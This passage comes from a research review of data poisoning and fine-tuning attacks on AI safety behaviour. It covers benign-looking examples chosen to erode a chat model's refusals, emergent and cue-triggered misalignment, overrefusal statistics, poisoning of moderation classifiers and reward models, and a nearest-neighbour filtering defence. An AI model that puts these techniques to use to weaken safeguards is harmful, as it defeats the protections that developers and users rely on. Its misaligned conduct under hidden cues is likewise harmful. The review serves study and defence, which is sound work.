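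The language-model rows cannot be ranked by count either. Hu and colleagues' documents average about 200 tokens and Souly and colleagues' about 1,680, so 2,500 of Hu's contain only slightly more text than 250 of Souly's. The rows also measure success differently. Perplexity describes the text a model writes and cannot be converted into a success rate, and a rate over 32 tries is always at least as high as the rate for one. Hu and colleagues' two rows also use different triggers, so the 1.4% should be compared with the rare trigger's result at the larger budget, which averaged 10.5%.

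The two most similar attacks in the table are Carlini's and the one by Geiping and colleagues. Both tried to make a model give one CIFAR-10 picture a specific wrong label. Carlini used a tenth as many poison images, but the model in that attack trained on labels it had guessed itself, while the model Geiping and colleagues attacked had a correct label for every image.

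## Can harmless examples move a language model's refusal boundary?

A backdoor attaches a new response to a rare trigger, so little in the clean data opposes it. A refusal boundary, however, already exists, and an attacker who wants to move it without openly harmful data must use harmless requests with ordinary, helpful answers. Some researchers have selected such examples from public datasets, while others have constructed harmless requests that the model initially refuses.

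### How a model learns to refuse, and what else it refuses

Developers usually teach refusal after the main training, either by training the model on harmful requests paired with refusals or by training it to prefer the safer of two answers to the same request. This does not take many examples. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) started from a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters that answered 6.2% of harmful test requests. Training it on another 256 safety examples brought that rate to zero.

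Some developers have the model write its own refusals. *Safety for Whom?* describes prompting a model to refuse a harmful request and keeping the answer only if a second model classifies it as a refusal. A single attempt failed for 20% of the harmful requests, and repeated attempts with stronger prompting reduced the failures to 0.2%. A developer who drops the failures may lose the hardest cases, which are probably the most informative about where the boundary should be.

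Training a model to refuse a harmful request also doesn't show it which part of the request was harmful. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), models learn to associate refusal with the harmless parts of those requests too, such as a plea for help or an innocent event. They then refuse other harmless requests more often when the activations for those requests are close to the activations for these harmless parts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) likewise describes how stronger training against toxic requests increases refusals of harmless ones that look similar. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) traces a significant part of the problem to the stock refusal sentence in the training answers.

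Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, recorded several models' last-layer activations and reduced them to two dimensions. Harmful requests formed one cluster and plainly harmless ones another, and the harmless requests that models tend to refuse often lay near the border between the two. They then used these positions to find more harmless requests that models tend to refuse. The smallest Llama 2 model refused 61% of the requests they selected, compared with 6% of the pool they had selected from. For the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model tested, the rates were 2.1% and 1.6%.

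The search began from requests that several models had already refused, so it partly found more requests like them. A two-dimensional plot of a space with thousands of dimensions can also show points close together that are far apart in the full space. Still, the Llama 2 result is decent evidence that position in feature space predicts needless refusal, at least for a very cautious model.

### Choosing ordinary examples that resemble harm

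If some harmless examples are similar to harmful ones, training on them might weaken refusal more than training on other harmless examples. He, Xia and Henderson (2024) tested this in *What is in Your Safe Data?* with Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers, after removing entries with harmful or safety-related keywords. They ranked the remaining examples, unaltered, in two ways by similarity to ten harmful requests with harmful answers, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the top 100.

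The simpler ranking compared activations at the end of each answer. The other compared gradients, and favored examples that would train the model towards the harmful answers and away from safe answers to the same ten requests. Gradient matching alters pixels to make gradients align in this way, whereas He and colleagues only searched for examples whose gradients already did.

| 100 training examples | From Alpaca | From Dolly |
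|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| Most similar activations | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| Most similar gradients | 66.5% | 53.3% |

*Share of 520 harmful requests that the retrained model answered with what a judging model gave the highest harmfulness score. Averages of five runs from He and colleagues.*

The original model scored zero, and training on 100 openly harmful examples raised the score to 65.8%, so the best harmless selections did about as much damage as harmful data. The selections also worked on models that weren't used to choose them. With the Alpaca examples chosen by activations, Llama-3-8B reached 57%, compared with 26% for random examples, and Gemma-7B reached 49%, compared with 34%.

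Closeness to harm may not be the reason. Many of the selected examples were lists or mathematics questions, which have nothing to do with crime. A hundred mathematics examples picked by keyword gave a score of 56%, and rewriting the answers of the random examples as lists raised their score from 13% to 56%. He and colleagues suggest that such examples change how an answer begins, so that the model starts with the first item of a list instead of an apology. This fits an explanation reviewed in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer.

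The rankings also sometimes failed. When He and colleagues used gradients without the comparison with safe answers, the 100 *least* similar Dolly examples gave 48% and the most similar only 5%. The ranking by activations was also reversed on a collection of school mathematics problems, with 18% for the most similar examples and 47% for the least similar. The gradient ranking that included the comparison with safe answers was more reliable, but it measures the direction in which an example pushes the model, not where the example lies.

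### Outliers, and examples chosen at random

In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for outliers, examples that would change the model unusually strongly, without using any harmful reference examples. They scored each example by its self-influence, which is the squared length of its gradient.

At first, this method selected mostly examples with extremely short answers. Training on those weakened refusal, but the model then answered harmful requests in only a word or two, which limits the harm. After a correction for answer length, training on 100 selected examples from Alpaca raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's average harmfulness to 3.47 on a scale from 1 to 5, and 100 from Dolly raised it to 3.71. Random examples gave 1.13 for Alpaca and 1.21 for Dolly, while openly harmful examples gave 3.55. The method from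 He et al. scored 3.52 and 3.40 on the same two datasets, so the two methods performed about equally.

Guan and colleagues also mixed the outliers into 2,000 ordinary Dolly examples. Even at 1% of the data, the outliers made the model noticeably more harmful than random examples did. As in the earlier study, the selected examples also made other models more harmful, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

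Outliers work as well as examples that resemble harm, so resemblance may not be the main cause. Guo and colleagues found stronger evidence against it. When they retrained all the weights of Llama 3.1 on 100 random Alpaca examples, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 6% to 76%. The share still rose to 53% with the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety, according to a version of He and colleagues' gradient ranking. It rose to 67% with the 100 examples rated safest by Guan and colleagues' selection method, and on a model with extra safety training, those examples did more damage than random ones. The choice of examples therefore affects how far refusal falls, but in this setting almost any examples will lower it.

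Part of that fall may be due to general damage to the model. The same kind of training cut Llama 3.1's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 69% to 55%. General damage is a less likely explanation for Qwen2.5, which lost less than five points on MMLU while the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 7% to 64%.

The training method mattered even more than the examples. LoRA, which uses less compute, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. With LoRA, Llama 3.1 answered 2.4% of harmful requests after 100 examples and 45% after 5,000. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that training a model on its own answers to Alpaca and Dolly questions did far less harm than training it on the human-written answers. This suggests the damage comes from having to learn something new rather than from the mechanics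 of training.

This helps explain a disagreement with Wang and colleagues, who call the effect of earlier harmless datasets "comparatively modest" in their study of safety offset learning. They trained three newer models on He and colleagues' 100 Alpaca examples, and average harmfulness on the same 520 requests was between 1.04 and 1.59 out of 5. He and colleagues had reported 4.0 for Llama 2. But Wang and colleagues used LoRA, as well as different models and a different judge, so their result does not show that the original was wrong.

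They add that their content filter flagged examples in some of the earlier datasets as harmful, including 5.0% of a role-play dataset meant to make models obedient and 0.6% of ordinary Alpaca. It flagged none of He and colleagues' 100 examples, so hidden harmful content probably doesn't explain that result.

### When a change on harmless requests spreads

Wang and colleagues' own experiment is best read as a test of whether training a model to answer harmless requests it wrongly refuses generalises to harmful requests that were not in the training data. Training on openly harmful examples teaches a model to answer where it used to refuse. Training on a wrongly refused harmless request paired with a helpful answer involves the same change.

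The study trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under nine conditions. Before training, it measured how often the model refused the harmless training requests, which shows how large a change the training required. After training, it counted how often the model responded to harmful requests without a refusal phrase. In some conditions, a surface cue set the training requests apart, so the model could learn to ignore the cue and otherwise refuse as before. The other conditions offered no such simple rule.

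| Surface cue available? | Refusal of training requests before | Compliance with harmful requests after |
|---|---|---|
| No | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| No | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| No | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Yes | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Yes | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Yes | 0.64 | 0.06 |

*Six of the nine conditions, from Wang and colleagues.*

In the rows with 0.91 and 0.94, the model refused the training requests almost equally often, yet its later compliance with harmful requests differed by a factor of fourteen. Initial refusal predicted compliance among the conditions without a cue, but hardly did so across all nine conditions. So for compliance to rise, it seems that the training must require a large change and the model must have no easier way to make it.

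Training settles on a small change that fits the examples, and moves the boundary only when no smaller change is enough. Two earlier results also fit this pattern. Shafahi and colleagues' network moved its representation of a poisoned frog image back among those of other frogs without moving the boundary, because that was enough to fit the label. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, a model associated using German with the number task rather than the name, until clean data ruled out the task as the cue.

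Wang and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance, though a gap between 0.05 and 0.69 is unlikely to be. They also have no way to measure in advance whether a dataset offers a shortcut, so for now the idea is more useful for explaining results than for predicting them.

They then built a larger set of harmless examples meant to satisfy both conditions, and trained models of 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 1,000 of them. Average harmfulness rose to between 2.08 and 2.82 out of 5, compared with 1.00 to 1.13 for ordinary Alpaca examples and about 4.6 to 4.7 for openly harmful ones. The harmless examples did much less damage than the harmful ones. Counting refusal phrases hides this difference, because by that measure the 8-billion-parameter model complied with 94% of harmful requests, even though its average harmfulness score was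 only 2.82.

A more controlled test kept the answers the same and varied only how often the model initially refused the requests. Before training, the model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests in four sets of 100 examples. Training on these sets gave harmfulness scores of 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively. These results are good evidence that the size of the change matters, though each score again comes from a single run.

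The number of these examples may matter more than their share. In a training set of 1,000, most of the rise in compliance came after their share passed 70%. But when Wang and colleagues kept 1,000 of these examples and added 2,000 dialogue summaries, compliance stayed at 0.96, though the share fell to a third. Adding 2,000 mathematics problems instead lowered compliance to 0.56, so the kind of added data matters as well.

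Wang and colleagues ran a control to test whether the switch from refusing to answering causes the damage. They trained two models on the same requests with refusals as the answers, which should do no damage if the switch is the cause. Neither model complied with any harmful requests, but one also refused every harmless request and the other refused two thirds of them. A model that refuses nearly everything will also refuse harmful requests, so the result doesn't show whether the switch is the cause, and they report the control as unresolved.

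### Did the concept of harm move, or only the behavior?

A model might answer a harmful request because it no longer represents the request as harmful, or it might represent the request as harmful and answer anyway. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that whether a model represents a request as harmful doesn't always match whether it refuses. At the last word of the user's request, the model's activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, even for harmful requests that the model went on to answer. At the end of the full prompt, after the formatting that chat programs add, they clustered by whether the model would refuse.

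Zhao and colleagues computed a direction in feature space from each point. One runs from harmless to harmful, and the other from accepting to refusing. The two are nearly at right angles in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. *HARC* (2026) also found separate directions in five model families, and in Llama 3.1 the directions differ most in the late layers.

Pushing a model's activations along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes it refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone are not evidence that the two directions mean different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm and telling the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", but pushing them along the refusal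 direction generally left it at "No".

The first of these results is more convincing. "No" is the kind of word that the refusal direction promotes, as an exchange in the comments on the paper's LessWrong post pointed out, so a model pushed that way might say "No" regardless of what it represented about harm.

Zhao and colleagues found the harmfulness signal largely unchanged after models were trained to accept harmful requests. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 300 harmful examples each. The retrained models complied with 97% to 98% of harmful requests, but a probe could still separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly. Because Tian and colleagues fitted a new probe to each retrained model, their result shows that the information is still there, but not that the model still stores it in the same way. Cao and colleagues'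 frozen probe is better evidence on that point, and their models had trained on harmless data, which is closer to the case here.

Guo and colleagues copied the final layer's activations from the original model into the retrained one at the point where the answer begins, which restored 97% of the original preference for refusing. Those activations almost completely determine the next word, so copying them was almost certain to work. They also found that after training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful answers back to zero. This is stronger evidence that the model had kept the distinction between harmful and harmless, since relearning it would presumably take more than ten examples.

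Together these results favor the view that training mostly changes what the model does with its assessment of a request, and leaves much of the assessment in place. This may also be why the change spreads so widely. Zhao and colleagues report that the harmfulness direction varies between kinds of harm, while the refusal direction is much the same for all of them. Training that weakens the refusal direction would therefore weaken refusal for every kind of harm. They suggest this as one possible cause of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave more broadly. Nobody has yet settled whether it also explains safety offset learning, and Wang and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

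### Moving the boundary on purpose

Developers also train models on requests near the refusal boundary to stop needless refusals. Pan and colleagues used the harmless requests they had found there for preference training, which reduced refusals only slightly. On their benchmark, Llama 2's refusal rate fell from 32.6% to 31.8%, and Qwen2.5's from 25.4% to 23.9%. Training on randomly chosen requests of the same general kind lowered the rates slightly less, to 32.3% and 24.7%. Pan and colleagues read this as support for targeting the boundary, but differences this small are weak evidence.

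*Safety for Whom?* got a much larger effect by training on both sides of the refusal boundary. The goal was for Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering other political questions. Training on refusals alone raised refusal of the manipulative requests from 9% to 85%. It also raised refusal of safe but alarming-looking requests from 2% to 74% on a standard test of 250.

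The remedy was to add training pairs of requests on the same topic, one harmful and one harmless. On 1,539 new pairs, this cut refusals of the harmless requests from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the harmful ones fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. That is roughly 440 fewer needless refusals and 64 fewer justified ones. The training sets were not perfectly matched, so the added pairs may not account for all of the change.

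The harmless half of each pair resembles the material in Wang and colleagues' attack, since both teach a model to answer harmless requests that it might otherwise refuse. A model trained only on such requests can fit them by refusing less in general. That no longer works when the model must also refuse a harmful request on the same topic, so it has to rely on whatever distinguishes the two. *Safety for Whom?* also penalised the model for drifting from its original answers to harmless requests, which probably helped. Even so, refusal of the harmful requests fell by four points, which a developer who measured only needless refusals would not have noticed.

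## Are safety concepts easier to shift than ordinary ones?

Training on a hundred ordinary examples can make a chat model answer most harmful requests. This doesn't show that refusal is unusually easy to shift, because the same training might damage ordinary concepts just as much. A fair test would target a safety concept and an ordinary one in the same model, with the same number of poison examples and the same definition of success. The two concepts would also have to be about equally common in the clean training data, since Nightshade needed more poison for concepts with more clean pictures. No published study appears to meet all these conditions, so any answer has to rest on partial comparisons.

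### The closest comparisons

Guo and colleagues compared refusal with accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 on 256 safety examples and another on science questions, then trained both on 100 Alpaca examples. After the Alpaca training, the share of harmful test requests that the first copy answered rose from zero to 85.7%, while the second copy's science accuracy fell only from 90.9% to 77.4%. For Qwen2.5, the share rose from zero to 72.4%, and science accuracy fell from 96.1% to 91.4%.

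The gap is large, but the two abilities differ in more than their subject. Llama 3.1 scored 92.6% on the science test before the extra science training, so it had learned its science much earlier than refusal, and from far more text. The scales also differ, because a model that has forgotten all its science still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing, while a model that has lost refusal can answer every harmful request.

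Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, matched the poison budgets more closely, but in separate models. They trained some classifiers on 7,703 comments to detect hate speech, and others on 6,920 sentences to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. For both tasks, they added a trigger to 2% of the training examples and left the labels correct. Averaged over four kinds of trigger, the attack on the language model BERT succeeded 63.6% of the time for hate speech and 64.9% for film reviews. A fifth attack succeeded more often for hate speech (84.8%) than for film reviews (62.4%).

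On a second, larger dataset of film reviews, the first four attacks averaged 87.6%. Results therefore differed more between the two film-review datasets, which involve the same ordinary concept, than between hate speech and the first film-review dataset. However, these attacks are backdoors, which can leave the boundary between hateful and harmless comments unchanged.

Two other designs have part of what this comparison needs. *PoisonBench* (2024) poisons 5% of one preference dataset to damage a model's helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness or instruction-following, but does not compare any of these with an ordinary concept like "dog". *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) tests sentiment and toxicity tasks in the same poisoned model, but it poisons three sentiment datasets and two toxicity datasets, so the budgets are uneven.

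### Late training and vague boundaries

Safety behavior might be fragile partly because developers add it late and with little data. Guo and colleagues' results partly test this, because they also trained some models on about 10,000 safety examples instead of 256. After the same 100 Alpaca examples, Llama 3.1 answered 59.6% of harmful requests with the larger safety set, compared with 85.7% with the smaller one, and Qwen2.5 answered 67.5% compared with 72.4%. The extra data helped, but both models still answered most of the harmful requests, so a shortage of data cannot be the whole explanation.

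The way refusal works may matter more. When Guo and colleagues made the damaged Llama models begin each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", the share of harmful answers fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the model trained on 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one trained on 10,000. The model with more safety training had apparently retained more safe behavior, but it no longer began its answers with the words that would trigger that behavior. A science answer has no comparable opening that the rest depends on.

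Safety concepts are also vague. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers lack agreed definitions of terms such as deception, and cite a review in which four of nine safety benchmarks did not define what they measured. Vagueness could help an attacker, because honest annotators disagree about borderline cases and many labels for those cases are defensible. But nobody appears to have tested whether a vague boundary is easier to move, and many ordinary concepts, such as "fantasy art", are also vague.

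### Emergent misalignment

The most striking evidence that safety concepts are easier to shift is emergent misalignment, broad misbehavior that can follow narrow training. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight selected questions but only 6% on 48 that Betley and colleagues had set in advance.

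The control used the same kind of code, but the user asked for it as material for a security course. Models trained on this version showed little of the broad misalignment. Since the code had hardly changed, the original model seems to have generalised from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions. Insecure code is a bad answer to an ordinary request, so this is not clean-label poisoning, and the 6,000 examples are not comparable with the numbers used in feature-collision attacks.

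The control was less clean than it had seemed. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the educational version and found that it gave misaligned answers when the test question contained cues from the training data, such as a statement that the task was educational.

Mixing bad data with good produced the same pattern. In one test, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless dishes without fish. It gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when it was asked what to do when bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. In another test, 90% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary helpful conversation. GPT-4o's misalignment stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions, but reached 25% when it was told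 to format its answers as code.

As in Clarke and colleagues' dilution study, the clean data apparently taught the model when *not* to show the habit, so the result is closer to a backdoor than to a moved boundary. It also weakens the argument that developers would notice a shift in safety concepts because they test safety more closely than ordinary concepts. They probably do, but these models would have passed the usual tests.

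### The persona subspace

Nadaf contrasts two explanations of emergent misalignment. In the first, the model infers from the bad examples what kind of character is speaking, then behaves like that character everywhere. In the second, the misalignment spreads as a by-product of training, because some of the weights used for the narrow task also affect unrelated behavior.

To look for such a character, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B, before any bad training, process the same answer twice, once with instructions that described the speaker as reckless and once with instructions that described the speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical, any difference in the activations came from the description of the speaker. In each of four subjects, the largest differences defined a *subspace*, here a set of four directions in a 5,120-dimensional feature space. The four subspaces overlapped 657 times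 as much as random ones would.

Nadaf then trained the model on bad advice while removing these directions from its activations at every step. Afterward, 0.0% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 27.7% without the intervention and 27.5% when Nadaf removed a random subspace of the same size. Adding the directions to a model that had never seen bad training data made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. These tests are good evidence that the shared directions help produce the misalignment in this model.

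With the directions removed, the model also failed to learn the bad advice itself, and its score for giving such advice fell from 0.90 to zero. Perhaps it could no longer represent a reckless adviser. The results therefore do not show that the directions carry only the *spread* of bad behavior. Removing the directions after training eliminated only about a third of the misaligned answers. All the results come from one model, in which the original control did not work as expected. Judged misalignment was 1.8% to 5.2% after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

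Nadaf also spread a fixed amount of bad advice, about 230,000 tokens, over four subjects instead of one. The main measure was the probability the model gave to a set of prewritten misaligned answers. On a logarithmic scale, this rose by about 13 units more than when Nadaf merged four models, each trained on one subject. But the total rise was 128 units, and harmless data of the same size and variety produced a rise of 115, so most of the increase had little to do with bad advice.

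Judged answers did not confirm the effect of adding subjects, so it is too early to conclude that variety makes bad data more harmful. The rate of misaligned answers was 26.9% with four subjects and averaged 15.4% with one, but chance could explain the difference. A mixture of only code and finance reached 41.0%.

### Does the spread depend on harm?

Writing styles have shared directions too, as good and bad characters do. In Nadaf's measurements, the directions that separate styles, such as formal from casual, overlapped across subjects even more than the persona directions did, at 0.80 compared with 0.51 on a scale where 1 is complete overlap. The effects of narrow training on style might therefore spread just as widely.

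Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) studied a closely related question in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They trained language models on bad answers in one of twelve combinations of subject and task, such as financial advice or medical tutoring. The resulting misalignment spread more to the same task in other subjects than to other tasks in the same subject.

They then built an artificial world in which nothing is harmful. A small model learned to process sequences of meaningless steps, and each task had two valid answers. In one task, for example, both the last step of the sequence and the first were valid. They trained the model to prefer one kind of answer in every task, then trained it to give the other kind in a single combination of task and subject. Its preference changed in other combinations too, again more readily within the same task.

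Neither answer was safer than the other, so the spread cannot have depended on harm. Refusal and the artificial preference are both general preferences, added near the end of training, for one of two things the model could already do. The evidence so far best supports the view that safety behavior is vulnerable to such shifts because of how developers train it, and that an ordinary preference trained the same way would be similarly vulnerable. However, the artificial model is very small, and the experiment had no preference learned early in training to compare with the late one.

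Repair also spread, as training on good answers from almost any one of the twelve combinations brought misalignment close to zero on a broad set of questions. Dubiński and colleagues took models trained on insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 examples of good conversation. But these models still gave misaligned answers when prompts contained code-related cues, so a repair that looks complete on general questions may be incomplete.

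Outside this artificial setting, ordinary concepts and preferences also shift with little data. About 50 Nightshade images were often enough to disrupt what an image generator drew for "dog". In an earlier experiment described by Askin and colleagues, a model trained on lists of numbers written by a model that preferred owls came to prefer owls too.

### How much of the shift is real?

Any comparison of safety with other concepts depends on how researchers count unsafe answers. Usually a second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and an answer below 30 counts as misaligned. Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different judging models and slightly different rules, and the measured misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

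*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examines the effect of the cutoff alone, for a training method that reduces emergent misalignment. The method lowered the misalignment rate in at least 96% of 75 runs at every cutoff from 20 to 40, but the average reduction grew from 1.6 to 6.7 percentage points as the cutoff rose. The direction of an effect is therefore more reliable than its size, but judging whether one concept is easier to shift than another requires comparing sizes. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* also reports that even trivial changes to the training setup can change safety scores by a surprising amount.

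Some of the measured misalignment also appears after harmless training. Gupta and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on unpopular opinions about art and design, and 5.9% of its coherent answers to unrelated questions counted as misaligned. Training on crude but harmless answers about bodily functions gave 4.5%. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) used people's answers from a chemistry forum. Training on the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and training on the most upvoted ones also did, to a lesser degree. One possible explanation is forgetting, in which any new training overwrites part of what the model learned before, including its safety training.

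Forgetting would not affect every question equally. Zhang and colleagues could predict 20% to 50% of the variation in later alignment scores from the model's activations on each question before the narrow training. Similarly, Xu and colleagues found that clean networks can be used to predict which pictures will be easy to poison. Misalignment generally increased as Zhang and colleagues' model fit its narrow training data more closely, and none of the several learning schedules they tried clearly reduced misalignment without worsening the fit.

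The most careful measurements come from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight open models on thirteen datasets and tested eight kinds of bad behavior with 3,202 questions, leaving out questions on the subject of the training data. Their score for each behavior is

(rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before),

so a rise from 40% to 70% scores 0.5, because it uses up half of the remaining room.

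| Model | All eight behaviors | Deception | Made-up facts | Dangerous content | Weapons of mass destruction | Change in ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.730 | 0.643 | 0.176 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.406 | 0.275 | 0.080 | −1.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.200 | 0.083 | 0.035 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.000 | +0.3 |
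| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.000 | +0.2 |

*Five of the eight models, averaged over the training datasets. Results from Domingues and colleagues.*

In the six models that changed most, made-up facts, a fairly ordinary failing, increased more than dangerous content did, and help with weapons of mass destruction increased less than either. This counts against the idea that the most safety-critical behavior is the easiest to shift. The comparison is imperfect, though. Many of the training datasets consist of wrong answers, so they may teach a model to give wrong answers more directly than they teach it to describe weapons. The scoring also counts a refusal as a good answer to a dangerous request but leaves refusals out of the measure of made-up facts.

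For twelve of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained each model on the same prompts with good answers, and those models hardly changed. So forgetting caused by training in general explains little of the shift in this study. A loss of ability may explain more of the shift in Ministral, which changed most, but not in Llama, which lost much less ability and still changed the second most.

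The differences between models are larger than most differences between behaviors. Qwen3.8 barely changed, possibly because the training method left some components of most of its layers untouched. The concepts that are easiest to shift in one model may therefore not be the easiest to shift in another.

### Moderation classifiers

Many services also use a separate classifier to screen requests or posts, and poisoning that classifier could let harmful material through without changing the chat model. Kirci and Gursoy's attack on hate-speech detectors is the clearest test of this. With about 150 poisoned comments, the attack's success rate on BERT ranged from 21% when the trigger was a writing style to 100% when it was an inserted sentence.

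Their main contribution is a method for choosing which comments to use. They trained a substitute classifier and picked the correctly labelled comments to which it gave the lowest probability of being in their own class. These are natural intermediate examples because they belong to the class, but the model places them near or beyond its boundary. Adding the trigger to them works well because little else in the text helps the model predict the label. Across 48 combinations of model, dataset and attack, choosing such examples raised the average success rate from 42% to 68%.

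The gain may be somewhat overstated. In many of the hate-speech runs where the attack never worked, the classifier's accuracy was exactly 86.0%, which suggests it had learned to give every comment the same label. Some of the failures with randomly chosen examples may therefore be failed training runs.

Training on harmless data can also make a moderation model stop refusing harmful prompts. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) trained three moderation models on 2,000 ordinary Alpaca examples. Out of 20 harmful prompts, Granite Guardian refused 17 before the training and none after it, and WildGuard refused seven before and one after. Hossain and colleagues suggest that moderation models are especially brittle because they concentrate their knowledge of harm in a few directions of feature space.

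The results do not fully support that explanation. Granite Guardian's output became too unclear to fit either category, so the model did not start approving harmful prompts. This looks like a general breakdown that an operator would soon notice. Counting refusals by keyword may also be a poor measure for these models, since even the original WildGuard refused only seven of the 20 prompts. WildGuard's activations separated harmful from harmless prompts equally well before and after training, so the distinction survived a change in behavior, as it did in the chat models.

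An attacker might also want a moderation model to reject too much. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes poisoned training data that pairs safe requests with refusals, so that the filter blocks legitimate users. According to *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025), users of the message board 4chan tried to poison Google's toxicity detector in 2016 by replacing slurs with the names of technology companies. The campaign is evidence that people will attempt such attacks, but not that they work.

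### Reward models

Developers often finish training a model by having people choose the better of two outputs. A *reward model* learns from these choices to score new outputs, and the main model then learns to produce outputs that score highly. Someone who shifts a boundary in the reward model can therefore change the main model without adding to its training examples.

*SAFER* (2025) shows that such an attack can be selective. It uses internal features of small reward models to find the comparisons that matter most for safety, then swaps the preferred and rejected answers. With 5% of the comparisons poisoned, the reward models became clearly worse at judging safety but stayed about as good at judging ordinary conversation. Because the method picked examples that affect safety, this result doesn't show that safety is easier to damage than ordinary conversation. The swapped labels are also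 wrong, so the attack differs from training on crafted intermediate examples.

*The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes BadReward, an attack on image generators that can work with honest labels. The attacker wants the generator to include a chosen concept whenever a prompt contains a trigger word or phrase, and submits pairs of images for people to compare. One image in each pair matches the prompt and looks harmless, but the attacker has altered it so that its features nearly match those of the chosen concept (a feature collision). The other image is visibly worse, so an honest annotator prefers the altered one.

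For each pair, the reward model learns by minimising

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)),

where r is its score for an image and σ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the gap between the scores grows. Since the preferred image has the features of the attacker's concept, the reward model learns to give those features a high score when the trigger is present. The generator then discovers that openly drawing the concept earns a high reward, and each round of training strengthens the habit. The attack also worked with methods that train the generator directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

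Duan and colleagues' best reported success rate on two versions of Stable Diffusion is 96.88%. Reward models for images are well suited to feature collisions because they often build on a public network such as CLIP and keep it frozen. Shafahi and colleagues succeeded with a single picture under the same conditions.

Poisoning during training on human preferences is also hard to correct, because little training comes after it. When Duan and colleagues poisoned an earlier stage, later training on clean preferences gradually weakened the effect. Training on human preferences is now common. In their survey of 14 image generators, all five with public technical reports since August 2025 used it, and none had reported using it before May 2025.

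The attack works only if the attacker can get images into the comparison process, which Duan and colleagues assume but did not test on a real platform. The attacker can choose a harmful concept or an ordinary one, such as a particular person's face, and the reward model will learn to favor either in the same way.

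## Which defences work against intermediate examples?

A feature collision has a built-in weakness, because a poisoned frog image placed among airplanes in feature space has a different label from its neighbours. Several defences look for this mismatch.

### Checking an example against its neighbours

*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes a filter that finds the k nearest neighbours of each training example in feature space. The filter removes the example if another label is more common among those neighbours than the example's own.

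Suppose k is 3 and an attacker has placed two poison frogs among many airplanes. At least two of each poison frog's three neighbours are airplanes, so "frog" is outvoted and the filter removes both images. If the attacker places four poison frogs close together, each can have the other three as its neighbours, and the filter keeps all four.

If k is more than twice the number of poison examples, they can't form a majority. The developer doesn't know that number but can choose a large k. Peri and colleagues recommend one to two times the size of the largest class, since much larger values remove too many good examples.

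The filter removed 799 of 800 feature-collision images and all 510 convex polytope images from attacks that had succeeded without a defence. None of the attacks worked afterwards. The filter also discarded 0.6% of the clean images in the feature-collision test and 4.3% in the convex polytope test. A simpler filter, which removes the images furthest from the centre of their class, caught 509 of the 510 convex polytope images but only 395 of the 800 feature-collision images.

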